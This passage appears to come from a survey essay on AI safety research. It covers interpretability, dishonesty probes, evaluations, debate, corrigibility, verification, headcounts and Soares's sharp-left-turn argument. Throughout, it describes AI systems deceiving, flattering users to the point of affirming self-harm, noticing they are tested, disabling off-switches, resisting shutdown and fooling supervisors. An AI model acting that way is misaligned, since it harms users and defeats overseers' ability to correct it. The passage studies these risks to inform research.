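The most ambitious approach is reverse engineering. Researchers look for a group of components that seems to perform some computation and describe that computation. They then test the description by altering the components and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that language models use trigonometry to do addition. Someone who understood a whole model this well could predict what it would do in a new situation or find a hidden goal, but explaining how a model adds two numbers is still far from explaining why it deceived someone. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work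 on reverse engineering full-time.

One obstacle is that a single artificial neuron usually helps represent many unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features". Each feature should ideally stand for one concept, so that a developer could monitor the feature for deception. The method became very popular. Arb Research's list for a single year includes 44 papers and posts on it, and an estimated 50 to 100 full-time equivalents worked on it.

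Sparse autoencoders have also disappointed people. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, which makes it hard to believe they uncover the model's own concepts. Other researchers got interpretable features out of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on practical tasks and made the method a lower priority.

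Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind now argue for "pragmatic" interpretability, in which researchers start from a safety problem, such as finding out whether a model has a hidden goal, and use the simplest tool that measurably helps. *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), a page on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety website, which accompanies Arb Research's survey, estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff work on this approach.

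Researchers often use a probe to detect dishonesty. They record a model's internal activity while it gives answers they have labelled honest or dishonest, train a simple classifier to tell the two apart, and run it on new answers. The labelling is difficult because a model that says something false may be lying, playing the part of a liar or merely wrong. A probe trained on the wrong examples may detect role-play instead of lying. Casper and Mindermann report that some companies now use interpretability to supplement their tests and to monitor models in use, but they think it unclear whether the newer techniques beat simpler ones.

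### Testing what models can do and tend to do

Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as break into a computer network. The evaluators choose a task, give the model suitable tools, try hard to get its best performance, and compare the score with a threshold above which more protection would be needed. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

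Other evaluations test what a model tends to do. Evaluators might set up a situation in which cheating or disobeying would help the model finish its job, and see how it behaves. They need to test both capabilities and tendencies, because a model that could sabotage a company but never would is less worrying than one that tries.

On the same website, *Evals* (2025) counts 34 papers on testing particular abilities and tendencies, 13 on how long a model can work by itself, 11 on whether it understands its own situation, and only six on weapons of mass destruction. The survey mostly leaves out misuse and doesn't cover companies' private tests, so the low figure doesn't show that evaluators neglect such weapons.

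Evaluators have become good at finding faults. In a 2025 competition, participants found over 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI products. Evaluators are much worse at showing that no fault remains, because a model may be capable of worse behaviour than anyone has seen. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests failed to catch that its GPT-4o model flattered and agreed with users excessively, and the model went on to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm.

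A newer problem is that models can sometimes tell they are being tested. When Apollo Research examined Claude 4.6, the model often remarked that it was being tested, so Apollo concluded that the results couldn't give reliable evidence of alignment. Evaluators can make their scenarios more realistic, but a model that is better at imitating people's work will probably also be better at noticing when the work is fake.

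### Using AI to supervise AI

Researchers designed debate for cases like the million lines of code that no engineer can follow. One system argues that the code is safe, another argues that it isn't, and a person or a weaker model judges. The second system only has to point to one dangerous line, and the judge only has to understand that line. If true claims are easier to defend than false ones, training the systems to win debates should train them to be honest and should let the judge supervise work far beyond the judge's own ability. But an honest debater may lose to a persuasive one when the judge can't follow the decisive point, so the method might fail with superhuman systems.

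Weak-to-strong generalisation studies the same problem using today's models. Researchers train a stronger model on labels from a weaker one, then check whether it copies the weaker model's mistakes or learns the task the labels were meant to teach. The weaker model stands in for people and the stronger one for a superhuman system. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), also from the Shallow Review website, estimates that only 2 to 20 FTEs work on this. Far more, perhaps 50 to 150 FTEs, work on using AI-generated critiques and preferences as training data, which also helps when human feedback is scarce.

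AI systems can also take over some of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods and data to correct ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted and largely preserved the model's general ability. However, the agents worked on failures that public benchmarks already measure. The central problem includes failures that people don't know how to measure, so an agent has no score to improve there.

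All of this work has to address who checks the supervisor. Casper and Mindermann call the unverified alignment of supervising AIs a core research gap, and a growing one, since companies already use AI to oversee their own AI development. A supervisor that shares the blind spots of the system it monitors adds little protection. Casper and Mindermann also warn of safetywashing, because better oversight methods could help companies build systems that people can't monitor.

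A related group of agendas assumes a capable model may be untrustworthy and looks for ways to monitor and contain it while still getting useful work from it.

### Theory

Some researchers doubt that experiments on today's models will reveal enough about much stronger ones. In agent foundations, they try to define mathematically what it means for a system to have a goal, make a decision or hold a concept. The learning-theoretic agenda, associated with the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, aims at a theory that covers both people and AI systems. This theory would define when an AI system is aligned with a person, and then specify what kind of training would produce an aligned system.

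Corrigibility, which means accepting correction or shutdown, shows why people think they need theory. An agent might score 1 if it finishes its task and 0 if someone switches it off first. If the chance of being switched off is *p*, its expected score is 1 − *p*. Disabling the switch raises that to 1, so the agent has a reason to disable it even though nobody gave it a desire to survive.

The obvious fix is to give the agent some score *v* for being switched off. If *v* is less than 1, the score for doing the job, the agent still prefers to disable the switch. If *v* is more than 1, it would rather be switched off than do the job. If *v* is exactly 1, it is indifferent, which is better, but it has no reason to keep the switch working or to tell its owner that the switch is broken. More elaborate proposals try to avoid all these outcomes without making the agent useless.

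The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on theory closer to real networks. Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one request in a billion. A million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of catching it. ARC wants to estimate such frequencies from the network's structure, and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

Its researchers have conjectured that for any network design, some such calculation does at least as well as random sampling, and they report methods that often do far better. But the conjecture is about an average over random networks of a given design. A trained model is not random, and one that deceptively appears safe might have its catastrophic behaviour exactly where the estimate is poor.

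Critics usually complain that theory will arrive too late or describe a kind of agent that nobody builds. MIRI's turn from mathematics to advocacy gives some support to the worry about timing. But theory costs little compared with training a frontier model, and nobody has an experiment that would settle how a system much cleverer than people will behave.

### Safety by construction

People working on "guaranteed-safe" AI want assurances similar to those engineers seek for a jet engine. Before the engine enters service, engineers test it for many hours and calculate how likely it is to fail dangerously. The guaranteed-safe approach needs three parts. The first is a world model, a mathematical description of what an action would cause. The second is a specification of which outcomes are acceptable. The third is a verifier, which checks a proof that the system's output meets the specification,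 or that the probability of it not doing so is no higher than a stated limit.

An AI system might, for instance, design a controller for part of an electricity grid and supply a proof that the controller never overloads a line. A simple, trusted program could check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI. But the guarantee depends on an accurate model of the world, which somebody has to write in enough detail. That is feasible for some software and perhaps for a power line, but much harder for an assistant that talks to people. Casper and Mindermann judge that current methods can't give strong assurances about frontier systems.

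Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different design in 2025, called Scientist AI. It would build explanations of the world and answer questions with probabilities, but it would have no goals of its own. It could act as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating the chance that each proposed action violated any plausible reading of the safety rules, and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

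A system with no goals has no reason to resist being switched off, so the idea, if it works, avoids the corrigibility problem. But people may not limit themselves to such systems. Customers want AI that does things for them, and a user could turn a good enough predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would achieve some aim and carrying out the answer.

### Many agents, and the institutions around them

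Most of this research deals with one system at a time. But a self-driving car that is safe among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which don't behave quite as people do. AI agents that trade, negotiate or delegate work to each other could fail in the same way, or could collude. Researchers study such cases in simulations and try to train agents to cooperate without becoming easy to exploit. Others want to give agents verifiable identities, so that someone can trace an action to the person responsible. According to Casper and Mindermann, methods for training cooperative agents exist in older branches of AI, but nobody has yet applied them to frontier systems. These failures are hard even to study, because they tend to appear when large numbers of agents interact rather than in a laboratory.

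Some researchers study institutions as well as AI systems. *Gradual disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI because each handover makes sense at the time. People lose control even though no AI system rebels. Aligning each AI with its owner might not prevent this, so these researchers ask which institutions would keep people in charge and how an AI should act when the people it serves disagree.

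They also try to notice social harm early. A 2026 study of posts in a Reddit forum about ChatGPT found that discussion of emotional dependence on the chatbot rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported the problem. This kind of signal is useful, but it could not show how common the dependence was, because people who post in the forum are not typical users.

### Governance research and verification

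Some governance research measures how long a rule can delay harm. Casper and Mindermann estimate that the best models with published weights are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. So a company's safeguard against a new form of misuse may protect people for less than a year before anyone can download a comparable model.

Much of this research is about how to check whether parties are keeping to an agreement. Suppose two countries agree not to train models above a certain size. Each might break the agreement in secret, or refuse to sign it because it expects the other to cheat. FlexHEG is working on hardware-enabled mechanisms, a kind of chip design in which a trusted part of each chip would record how much computation the chip has done, and perhaps what kind, and sign the record with a key that nobody can extract. An inspector could verify the signature without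 seeing the model or its training data.

The scheme can be trusted only if the chip can, and a government with a chip in its own data centre has plenty of time to tamper with it. Engineers would also have to make the mechanisms efficient, and manufacturers and data centres would have to adopt them. Governance researchers therefore need the companies and countries whose behaviour they hope to verify to cooperate.

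### Where the effort gathers

The work that companies need for their products has by far the most staff. Arb Research estimates that over 100 FTEs work on filters and other safeguards for models in use, in addition to the 500 or more on iterative alignment. Reverse engineering is the largest agenda without such an obvious commercial use, and many other agendas have fewer than 50 FTEs.

The Shallow Review also classifies each agenda by the problems it would help with if it succeeded. The problems come from a 2023 list by David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) gives the number of agendas that would help with each problem.

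| Problem, in plain terms | Agendas |
|---|---|
| Goals learned in training may not carry over correctly to new situations | 29 |
| A superintelligence could fool human supervisors | 26 |
| Human values are hard to specify | 24 |
| A superintelligence could hack the software that supervises it | 13 |
| Agents with very different goals will all tend to seek resources and survival | 8 |
| A contained system might escape | 8 |
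| An agent with a goal has reasons to resist correction (corrigibility) | 6 |
| The way humanity gets past the danger should be fair to everyone | 4 |
| People may be unable to bargain with a superintelligence as equals | 3 |
| Humanlike minds aren't necessarily safe | 3 |
| Someone else may deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 |
| Preventing a catastrophe may itself require dangerous abilities | 1 |
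| A plan that would work may be too complex for people to check | 0 |

An agenda can count towards several problems. The top three account for 79 of the 128 links, so research clusters around getting the right goals into a model and supervising it. The count gives every agenda the same weight whatever its size, so it can't show that specifying values gets four times as much effort as corrigibility. "Hyperstition studies", which examines how stories about AI in the training data affect a model's behaviour, has an estimated 1 to 10 FTEs and adds one to the total for specifying values. Iterative alignment has at least fifty times as many but adds nothing to any total, because its entry in the review lists none of the 13 problems.

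Low numbers need to be interpreted just as carefully. Only three agendas address the risk that someone else deploys an unsafe superintelligence first, but the usual answers to that risk are laws and treaties, which the review leaves out. The zero in the last row is also doubtful, because debate is meant to help people judge work too complex for them to check directly. The reviewers may have filed debate under fooling supervisors. Corrigibility is more likely to be truly neglected, since it is a technical problem within the review's scope. But someone who expects ordinary instruction-following to make models accept shutdown would see no need for a separate corrigibility agenda.

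The count also depends on Davidad's view of the problem. He is a leading advocate of guaranteed-safe AI, and he wrote the list partly to explain how he hoped to solve the problems on it. A researcher who expects the worst harm to come from fraud or from a gradual loss of human influence would write a different list, and different agendas would look neglected.

### Two ways of dividing the field

The Singapore Consensus is at least partly such a list. It organises research by the stages of a system's life, whereas Arb Research groups agendas mainly by method, with a branch each for interpretability and theory. The first area in the Consensus, risk assessment, covers finding out how dangerous a system is. The second, development, covers building it well, and the third, control, covers managing it once it is running. The fourth, societal resilience, covers preparing society for the failures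 that get through. The 2026 edition made resilience a separate area because incidents had kept growing despite efforts to prevent them.

These choices change what a reader sees as important. Interpretability takes up a large part of Arb Research's survey but only a short subsection of the Consensus, as one of several ways to verify a finished system. Sexual deepfakes and harm to vulnerable users, which Arb Research sets aside, are prominent in the Consensus. The Consensus has no separate area for agent foundations, and it covers corrigibility mainly as practical advice that people should be able to interrupt an AI agent. Neither document covers policy research, though the Consensus includes the hardware that would help enforce a policy.

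Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind use a simpler division in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). To deal with misaligned systems, they first try to build an aligned model, then add security measures to limit the harm if that fails. They think interpretability helps with both. This is a company's plan for its own models, so it gives less guidance on what everyone else should do.

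The Consensus drew on staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, as well as academics and officials, and looked for points of broad agreement. It therefore shows what a government could fund without much controversy, but is a poor guide to unpopular ideas that might turn out to matter. Casper and Mindermann also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents if companies had used them. For such harms, getting companies to adopt what already works may do more good than another research agenda, though the central problem has no established method to adopt.

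## Why nobody has a full picture of the field

Most of the staff numbers given so far come from surveys that one person or a small team compiled, largely by reading websites. The compilers usually acknowledge their work's weaknesses, but other people tend to repeat the numbers without the warnings.

### How people survey the field

Arb Research gathered more than 2,000 links to papers, posts and organisations for its 2025 survey of technical agendas, and kept about 700. Its reviewers went through a year of alignment papers, informal posts by researchers and Twitter. But they used only public information and spent two hours on each entry, which left little time for checking. They also admit that they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems someone can already write a paper about. The survey would probably miss a researcher who has spent a year working out what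 question to ask, or anyone whose ideas circulate in private documents.

A reader from AE Studio, a company that looks for overlooked approaches to alignment, reported that the survey's entry on the company's work listed three outputs under invented titles. The links were correct, but the titles read like a language model's guess at what it might have written. The entry also cited a critique that doesn't seem to exist, with a placeholder where the web address should be. The reviewers told another reader that they had written the survey themselves and had disclosed how they used language models. One bad entry doesn't discredit the rest, but it took someone who knew AE Studio's work to spot this one, and that person couldn't tell how many other entries had the same fault.

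The most detailed public headcount is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese found organisations with Google and an AI search tool, then visited their websites. He estimated each one's headcount from its staff page, LinkedIn and recent output, and calls the resulting numbers intuitive guesses. In September 2025 he put the totals at 620 full-time equivalents in technical work and 489 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, compared with his estimates of 300 and 100 for 2022.

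*Map of AI Safety v2* depends on users to tell its volunteers what to add, remove or change. This works for projects whose supporters look at the map, but the volunteers are less likely to learn that a project has closed quietly, or that one exists if its staff have never heard of the map.

The contractor who listed safety organisations for MATS in spring 2026 also attempted a census of their headcounts and yearly spending. The contractor's personal account, *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, leaves the totals to MATS, which owns the data and was expected to publish a formal report later in the year. The census describes the field just before a large inflow of money in 2026, so its figures will go out of date quickly.

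These surveys aren't independent. McAleese thanks Ryan Kidd of MATS for sharing data on organisations, and Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS, also paid for Arb Research's survey. Two surveys may agree only because they started from the same list.

### How far the total can move

An early reader commented that McAleese's technical table listed Apart Research twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. McAleese merged the rows into a single entry of 30. This removed 20 FTEs, but the total fell by only 16, from 620 to 604, because his first total had been four short of the sum of its rows. He also raised the non-technical total to 500.

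People who worked at the organisations thought some of McAleese's guesses were too low and others too high. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, while McAleese had guessed 10. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 staff worked on the governance of very advanced AI. McAleese also listed 10 full-time-equivalent staff for the China AI Safety and Development Association, the network with no staff of its own.

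The frontier companies make a much bigger difference to the count. McAleese counts 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. He included teams that work full-time on safety or interpretability, and acknowledges he may have missed many people who work on safety some of the time.

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson got a much higher number in March 2026, which she reported in Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* The companies wouldn't tell her how many safety staff they had, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to count them. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles, and identified 373 people at those three companies and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. It found 119 at Anthropic alone, three times McAleese's figure. It used a generous definition that included fellows on temporary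 contracts and even people in "bug bounty" schemes, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said the estimates were too low, but none supplied a better one.

Arb Research's figure of over 500 for iterative alignment is higher again, though many of those people probably think of themselves as product engineers.

The technical total therefore depends heavily on which company staff count:

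| Whom the total includes | Calculation | Technical FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Only groups outside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta | 604 − 90 | 514 |
| McAleese's corrected list | as published | 604 |
| The same list, with Glass.ai's figure for company staff | 604 − 85 + 373 | 892 |
| The same list, with everyone in iterative alignment | 604 − 90 + 500, or 604 + 500 | at least 1,014 to 1,104 |

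The last row is a range because nobody knows how many of the company researchers on McAleese's list are also among Arb Research's 500. The total roughly doubles from the first row to the last solely because of how people are counted. Including policy and advocacy staff would add about 500 to any of these totals. Most people on fellowships are also missing from all four. If each of the 2,000 or more people finishing technical fellowships in 2026 worked full-time for three months, they would add another 500 FTEs, though some programmes are shorter or part-time. Counting only direct work on aligning superintelligence would give a total far below 514.

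Growth rates are even less certain. McAleese estimates that technical FTEs have grown by 21% a year and non-technical FTEs by about 30%, but his model assumes that every organisation has had its 2025 staff since the year it was founded. The model therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, when the company was new. One reader who remembered 2015 thought at most 30 people were then working on existential risk from AI. The model had about 50, and McAleese agreed that its figure was too high. The same assumption hides growth inside organisations, since a group that has doubled its staff is counted at its current size for every earlier year.

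Other calculations from his data give different growth rates. His count of technical FTEs rose from 300 in 2022 to 604 in 2025, or about 26% a year, but some of that increase comes from McAleese finding groups he had missed before. The groups on the newer list that already existed in 2022 add up to 386 FTEs. Growth from 386 to 604 is only about 16% a year, but that figure leaves out hiring by existing groups. For non-technical work, his two totals imply growth of about 71% a year, more than twice his fitted rate.

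Another reader noticed that McAleese kept revising his figures for past years upwards, as if he kept finding people he had missed. The reader suggested that if this pattern continued, the true number might be 50% to 100% higher than his count. McAleese replied that he had included more organisations this time, but that his new model had also raised the figures for earlier years.

### Counting papers instead of people

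One way to avoid the problem with staff pages is to count what researchers publish. A project finished in 2026 had a language model read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences. The model classed 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The yearly count rose from nine in 2019 (0.3% of accepted papers) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), not including that year's NeurIPS, which hadn't yet taken place.

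The project also checked which safety papers had a visible connection to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2019, five of the nine did. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full text did, or about 16%. The true share must be somewhat higher, because the check used a fixed list of organisations and could miss an acknowledgement deep in an appendix. Even so, a headcount like McAleese's, which starts from a list of organisations, probably misses most of the people who write safety papers for these conferences.

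Conference papers also miss some of the field's work. Only nine of the 2,328 were about AI control, but Arb Research listed 22 pieces of work on control in a single year. Much of that work evidently appears in reports and on blogs. A funder looking for neglected topics in the conference data might conclude that hardly anyone works on control.

Rankings depend just as much on method. Crediting each paper to the organisation that seems to have led it puts MATS first among research organisations, with 48 papers to Google DeepMind's 42. DeepMind's count rises to 107 if every paper with a DeepMind author is included, because company researchers often co-author work that someone else leads.

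In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke tried to compare the companies by their publications. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and had a language model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The safety share of Anthropic's posts seemed to be falling steadily. Then a reader pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment blog, which Finke hadn't included.

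A second objection, which is harder to fix, is that companies publish very little of the research that makes their best models more capable, so outsiders can't work out what fraction of the research on those models is about safety. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of ordinary science, which makes its safety share look small. Finke warned at the start that his measurement was accurate but had a "dubious" connection to what he wanted to know.

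### Why so much of the work is out of sight

The companies are also quiet about their safety work. Finke says that safety researchers he knows at Google DeepMind have had trouble getting resources or permission to publish. His account is second-hand, but it fits a wider pattern. In autumn 2026, the safety non-profit Palisade Research released interviews about existential risk with people from AI companies, and most were with former employees. The blogger thezvi says in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that current staff are discouraged from discussing the subject, mainly by cultural pressure and sometimes by a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic.

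Some secrecy is sensible. A team that discovers how to get a model to help with a biological weapon has good reason to tell the developer and nobody else. Only three of the 2,328 conference papers are about biological risk, and an outsider can't tell whether researchers have neglected the subject or are keeping their results private.

People and money can also appear in more than one place. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, written by a contractor, identifies one man in senior positions at four organisations. He was a long-standing funder whose grants had often led to advisory or leadership roles. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative helps Coefficient Giving administer grants and manages expenses for 26 research groups, so a careless survey could count the same dollar several times. The Initiative also works on risks unrelated to AI. Non-Trivial, a programme for young researchers,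 spends an estimated 10% to 25% of its effort on AI risk, and the contractor wasn't sure how to count an organisation that works only partly on AI. Headcounts can also leave people out, including the contractor, who had spent weeks working on the field.

Many researchers who work on AI safety never use the label. A self-described language-model researcher might split his time evenly between new alignment methods and ordinary performance tests. McAleese's count would miss him, and McAleese agreed with a reader who said that it really measures people at AI safety organisations.

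China is badly covered too. McAleese's technical list has one Chinese entry, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs. A reader told him that many Chinese groups were missing, including a Beijing laboratory with "AI safety" in its name.

A website can make a project look more or less active than it is. Besides many dormant projects, the MATS contractor came across the Alliance for Secure AI Action, which had nine staff and had launched a six-figure advertising campaign in 2025. Its website had at first seemed to offer little more than a call to action, an email sign-up and republished news articles.

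### What this costs

The best evidence of duplicated work comes from the surveys of the field. McAleese, the MATS contractor and the map's volunteers each made a list of organisations, and readers still told McAleese about groups he had never come across. The people who counted conference papers built their own dataset because they couldn't find one. Researchers presumably also repeat one another's experiments, but there is little evidence of how often.

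Newcomers also have to piece the field together for themselves. Garg spent months applying for short-term research jobs in AI safety, mostly without success, and read one mentor's page after another along the way. In December 2026 Garg published *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, which analyses the public project lists of four fellowships, labelled by theme, to see which topics the field was training its next researchers to work on. Such lists are a good guide to what mentors want help with, but they leave out anyone who doesn't take fellows.

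Poor information can hide a gap in the field or make it harder to fill. A review of public documents on hiring, completed in April 2026, found almost nothing recent about what policy and governance organisations need. At least a few governance fellowships had left places unfilled despite plenty of applications. Suitable candidates may be scarce, but it is hard to train people for jobs when employers haven't published what they want. The same review relied heavily on MATS and on grantmakers at Coefficient Giving because they publish the most, so their view of what the field lacks carries extra weight, whether or not it is right.

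When people lack information, they rely on reputation. Employers trust a colleague's opinion of a candidate, and people judge whole companies in the same way. In Finke's social circle, the accepted view was that Anthropic devoted the most resources to safety, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied for second. His data seemed to contradict this, but the data were faulty, so the ranking was neither confirmed nor refuted. People may still use this ranking when choosing an employer or advising a government.

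Guesses can also get repeated as facts. *Safety Research & Resources*, a page on an online wiki, lists about 600 technical FTEs at 68 active organisations under the heading "Full-Time Researcher Headcount". Both figures are McAleese's estimates, and the number of organisations predates his correction. The page also compares 21% annual growth in safety with 30–40% and rates the mismatch "concerning". The higher figure matches a reader's rough guess about growth in capabilities research, left in a comment under McAleese's post. The reader based it on how fast a few companies had grown and how many machine-learning papers came out each year.

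### What people have tried

Publishing the underlying data has helped most so far, though it depends on a knowledgeable reader happening to look. Readers could find the duplicate in McAleese's table because he had published every row. Finke released his classifications when someone asked, and said he would probably need to make a second version. The conference project lets anyone look up a paper and read the language model's reason for classing it as safety.

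Others hope to automate the work. Arb Research's reviewers have considered updating their survey continuously instead of once a year, and the MATS contractor would like to use language models to keep maps of the field current. This would help them track dormant projects and staff changes. But if a model generates false titles, as one seems to have done for AE Studio, an automatic survey could add errors faster than readers correct them.

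MATS recommends standardised mentor evaluations for hiring. These could help a candidate whose mentor the employer doesn't know well, but they would cover only people who had already found a mentor.

The largest uncertainty in the headcount is the number of safety staff at the frontier companies, and better searching won't settle it. The companies could publish the number, but they declined when Olson asked. They would also have to say whom they were counting. Anthropic told her that safety was part of all its key teams and "not siloed into one function", so it could justify almost any number.

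## The view that only work on the hardest part of the problem counts

Someone with the strictest view of safety work would exclude most people in each of these headcounts. On this view, a project counts only if it addresses the part of the problem that will decide whether a superhuman system is safe. The test is whether an AI system far more capable than people would be safe if the project succeeded completely. A filter that stops today's chatbots from discussing nerve gas would fail this test even if it worked perfectly.

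The test doesn't take into account a project's odds of success. A project that addresses the core of the problem passes even if it is unlikely to succeed, while one that is certain to make next year's chatbot more honest may not pass. People who use the test believe that we may learn almost nothing about strong systems from success with weak ones. Their best-known argument comes from Nate Soares of MIRI.

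### Why good behaviour might not carry over

*A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, June 2022) argues that an AI system's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour will. Soares expects some system to become so good at general reasoning that it masters physics, biology and psychology without specific training for its most impressive feats. He compares this to humans reaching the Moon although evolution never selected anyone for building rockets. He calls the system's jump in ability the "sharp left turn", and all the evidence that the system behaves well would come from before it.

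His main analogy is also evolutionary. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, and it did so through hunger and sexual desire. When humans became clever enough to understand evolution, they didn't start eating and having sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without having children.

Soares also explains why he expects AI systems to become more capable without adopting their developers' goals. Training a system to play a game and training it to write software both teach it to plan and to form accurate beliefs, because those skills help with almost everything. He pictures good reasoning as a well that many kinds of system slide into. But a system can reason well in pursuit of any goal, and nothing pulls it as strongly towards its developers' goals: "There's no analogous alignment well to slide into." A capable system also has reason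 to avoid being switched off, so its growing skill undermines any training to accept shutdown.

He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its AI in video games and simulations. The AI learns to follow goals stated in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. "I guess we lucked out," the staff conclude. Then the AI takes the sharp left turn, after which it still thinks accurately but no longer accepts shutdown.

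Several researchers found the evolutionary analogy weak because natural selection couldn't look ahead, whereas developers choose the training data and can correct bad behaviour when they see it. One reader also pointed out that much human behaviour carried over, since people still tell stories, make friends and enjoy food as their ancestors did. The analogy supports Soares if the intended goal was to leave descendants, and his critics if it was the behaviour that evolution actually rewarded. Soares grants that developers have an advantage over natural selection, but doesn't think current proposals use it enough.

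Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that he considered the sharp left turn unlikely and planned for the futures he expected. Richard Ngo put the chance that Soares was right at perhaps 20%. A 20% chance is a strong reason for some people to work on the problem, but it doesn't mean that other work counts for nothing.

### The test applied to particular agendas

A month later, Soares's *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* went through about fifteen approaches, mostly as dialogues with imaginary versions of their supporters. He warned that he was probably misrepresenting some of them, and he hadn't shown most of the dialogues to the people concerned.

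Truthful AI, by Owen Cotton-Barratt and others, proposes developing AI systems that reliably tell the truth, so that developers could ask a system whether it was plotting against them. Soares compares this with a simpler task, getting an AI to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms bonded in a particular pattern, yet nobody knows how to train a system that would still pursue it after a sharp left turn. Truth is much harder to define, because someone has to decide what counts as manipulation and what a speaker may honestly leave out. Soares says that unless truthfulness is unusually durable, the proposal amounts to "Wouldn't it be nice if the tricky problems were solved".

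His discussion of Truthful AI clarifies how the test works. "Success" has to mean that the research a project actually plans works out. If it meant achieving the hoped-for outcome, Truthful AI would pass, because a superhuman system that always told the truth would be a huge advance. But any project could then pass by promising a safe superintelligence.

A Truthful AI co-author replied that the team had never been trying to solve the hard part. The co-author argued that standards of truthfulness might leave society better prepared for alignment, and that the topic might attract talented people who would otherwise work on something unrelated. The co-author couldn't yet see the hard part clearly, and feared that work aimed directly at it would turn out to be irrelevant. The reply said, "I don't want to accept the charge of missing the point." If that account is right, Soares's verdict on the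 proposal is correct but doesn't show that the work was a waste.

Soares also examined eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a research problem from ARC. A model may contain information it doesn't report, for example that a thief has fed a security camera a false picture. ARC wants to train a second system, a "reporter", to reveal that information. As Soares understood the plan, the reporter would learn alongside the model and warn developers when the model began to consider deception, so that they could remove the tendency with further training.

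He sees two ways for this to fail. First, the model's new abilities might not come from training, much as human technology accumulated in culture and books while human genes barely changed, so developers couldn't correct the model simply by adjusting its training. Second, the model might start thinking in concepts that the reporter can't interpret. A scientist who had learned to read what an animal sees from its brain activity would have the same trouble if the animal took up abstract mathematics. If the reporter could interpret those concepts, it would itself be a very capable system that somebody had to keep honest, the problem that Truthful AI left unsolved.

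Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, answered that the sharp left turn was too vague to guide research. He said ARC already writes down specific ways a model could succeed outside its training, such as reasoning through longer chains of logic or learning by trial and error after release, and then checks whether a proposed safety method would still work in each case. He asked Soares for an example of what the AI would be thinking when the reporter failed. Another ELK researcher said ELK was never meant to solve the sharp left turn, and that the plan didn't rely on asking an AI whether it was being deceptive, since the AI might not know.

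John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, agreed with Soares about method. He argued that if the hard part of a problem is working out how to state it precisely, working only on precisely stated difficulties guarantees failure. Christiano responded that "concrete" didn't have to mean "formal", and that people normally learn about a deep problem by attacking particular instances of it. This disagreement matters more than the verdict on ELK because it is about whether people can reach the hard part through easier problems.

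Wentworth's own agenda was one of the few that passed. He suspects that very different minds settle on many of the same concepts, because the structure of the world makes those concepts useful. If so, researchers might be able to find a chosen concept inside an unfamiliar AI, which would be a step towards making the AI pursue it. Soares doubted the idea but approved of the attempt, because success would solve a large part of the problem. So Soares doesn't require a single project to make a superhuman system safe by itself.

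Soares counted about three approaches, all with MIRI's support, that attacked part of the hard problem, and one or two more that could help if they worked far better than he expected. Another two might add a little safety. At least nine assumed the problem away or tried to avoid it. MIRI's prominence among the first three is less impressive than it looks, because MIRI funded, or offered to fund, nearly everyone whose work he thought would qualify. He expected work on the hard problem to take a century at its recent pace.

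Soares is milder than the view he inspired. He wants more interpretability research, though he expects it to play only a supporting role, and he praises people whose plans he thinks will fail. He objects to how the field divides its effort, which he compares to "a field of contingency plans with no work going into a Plan A". If two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated attempts on the hard part, he would start to like the odds of success, even if he doubted each attempt. He thinks "death by problem not assailed" is the most likely cause of disaster, and that the problem is about as hard as mastering other scientific fields.

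### When solving a problem could make things worse

Soares thinks most safety research does little about the main danger. Wei Dai argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) that some of it may add to the danger. Dai had long wanted more philosophers to work on alignment, but felt that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joining Anthropic was bad news, and came to the idea while wondering why.

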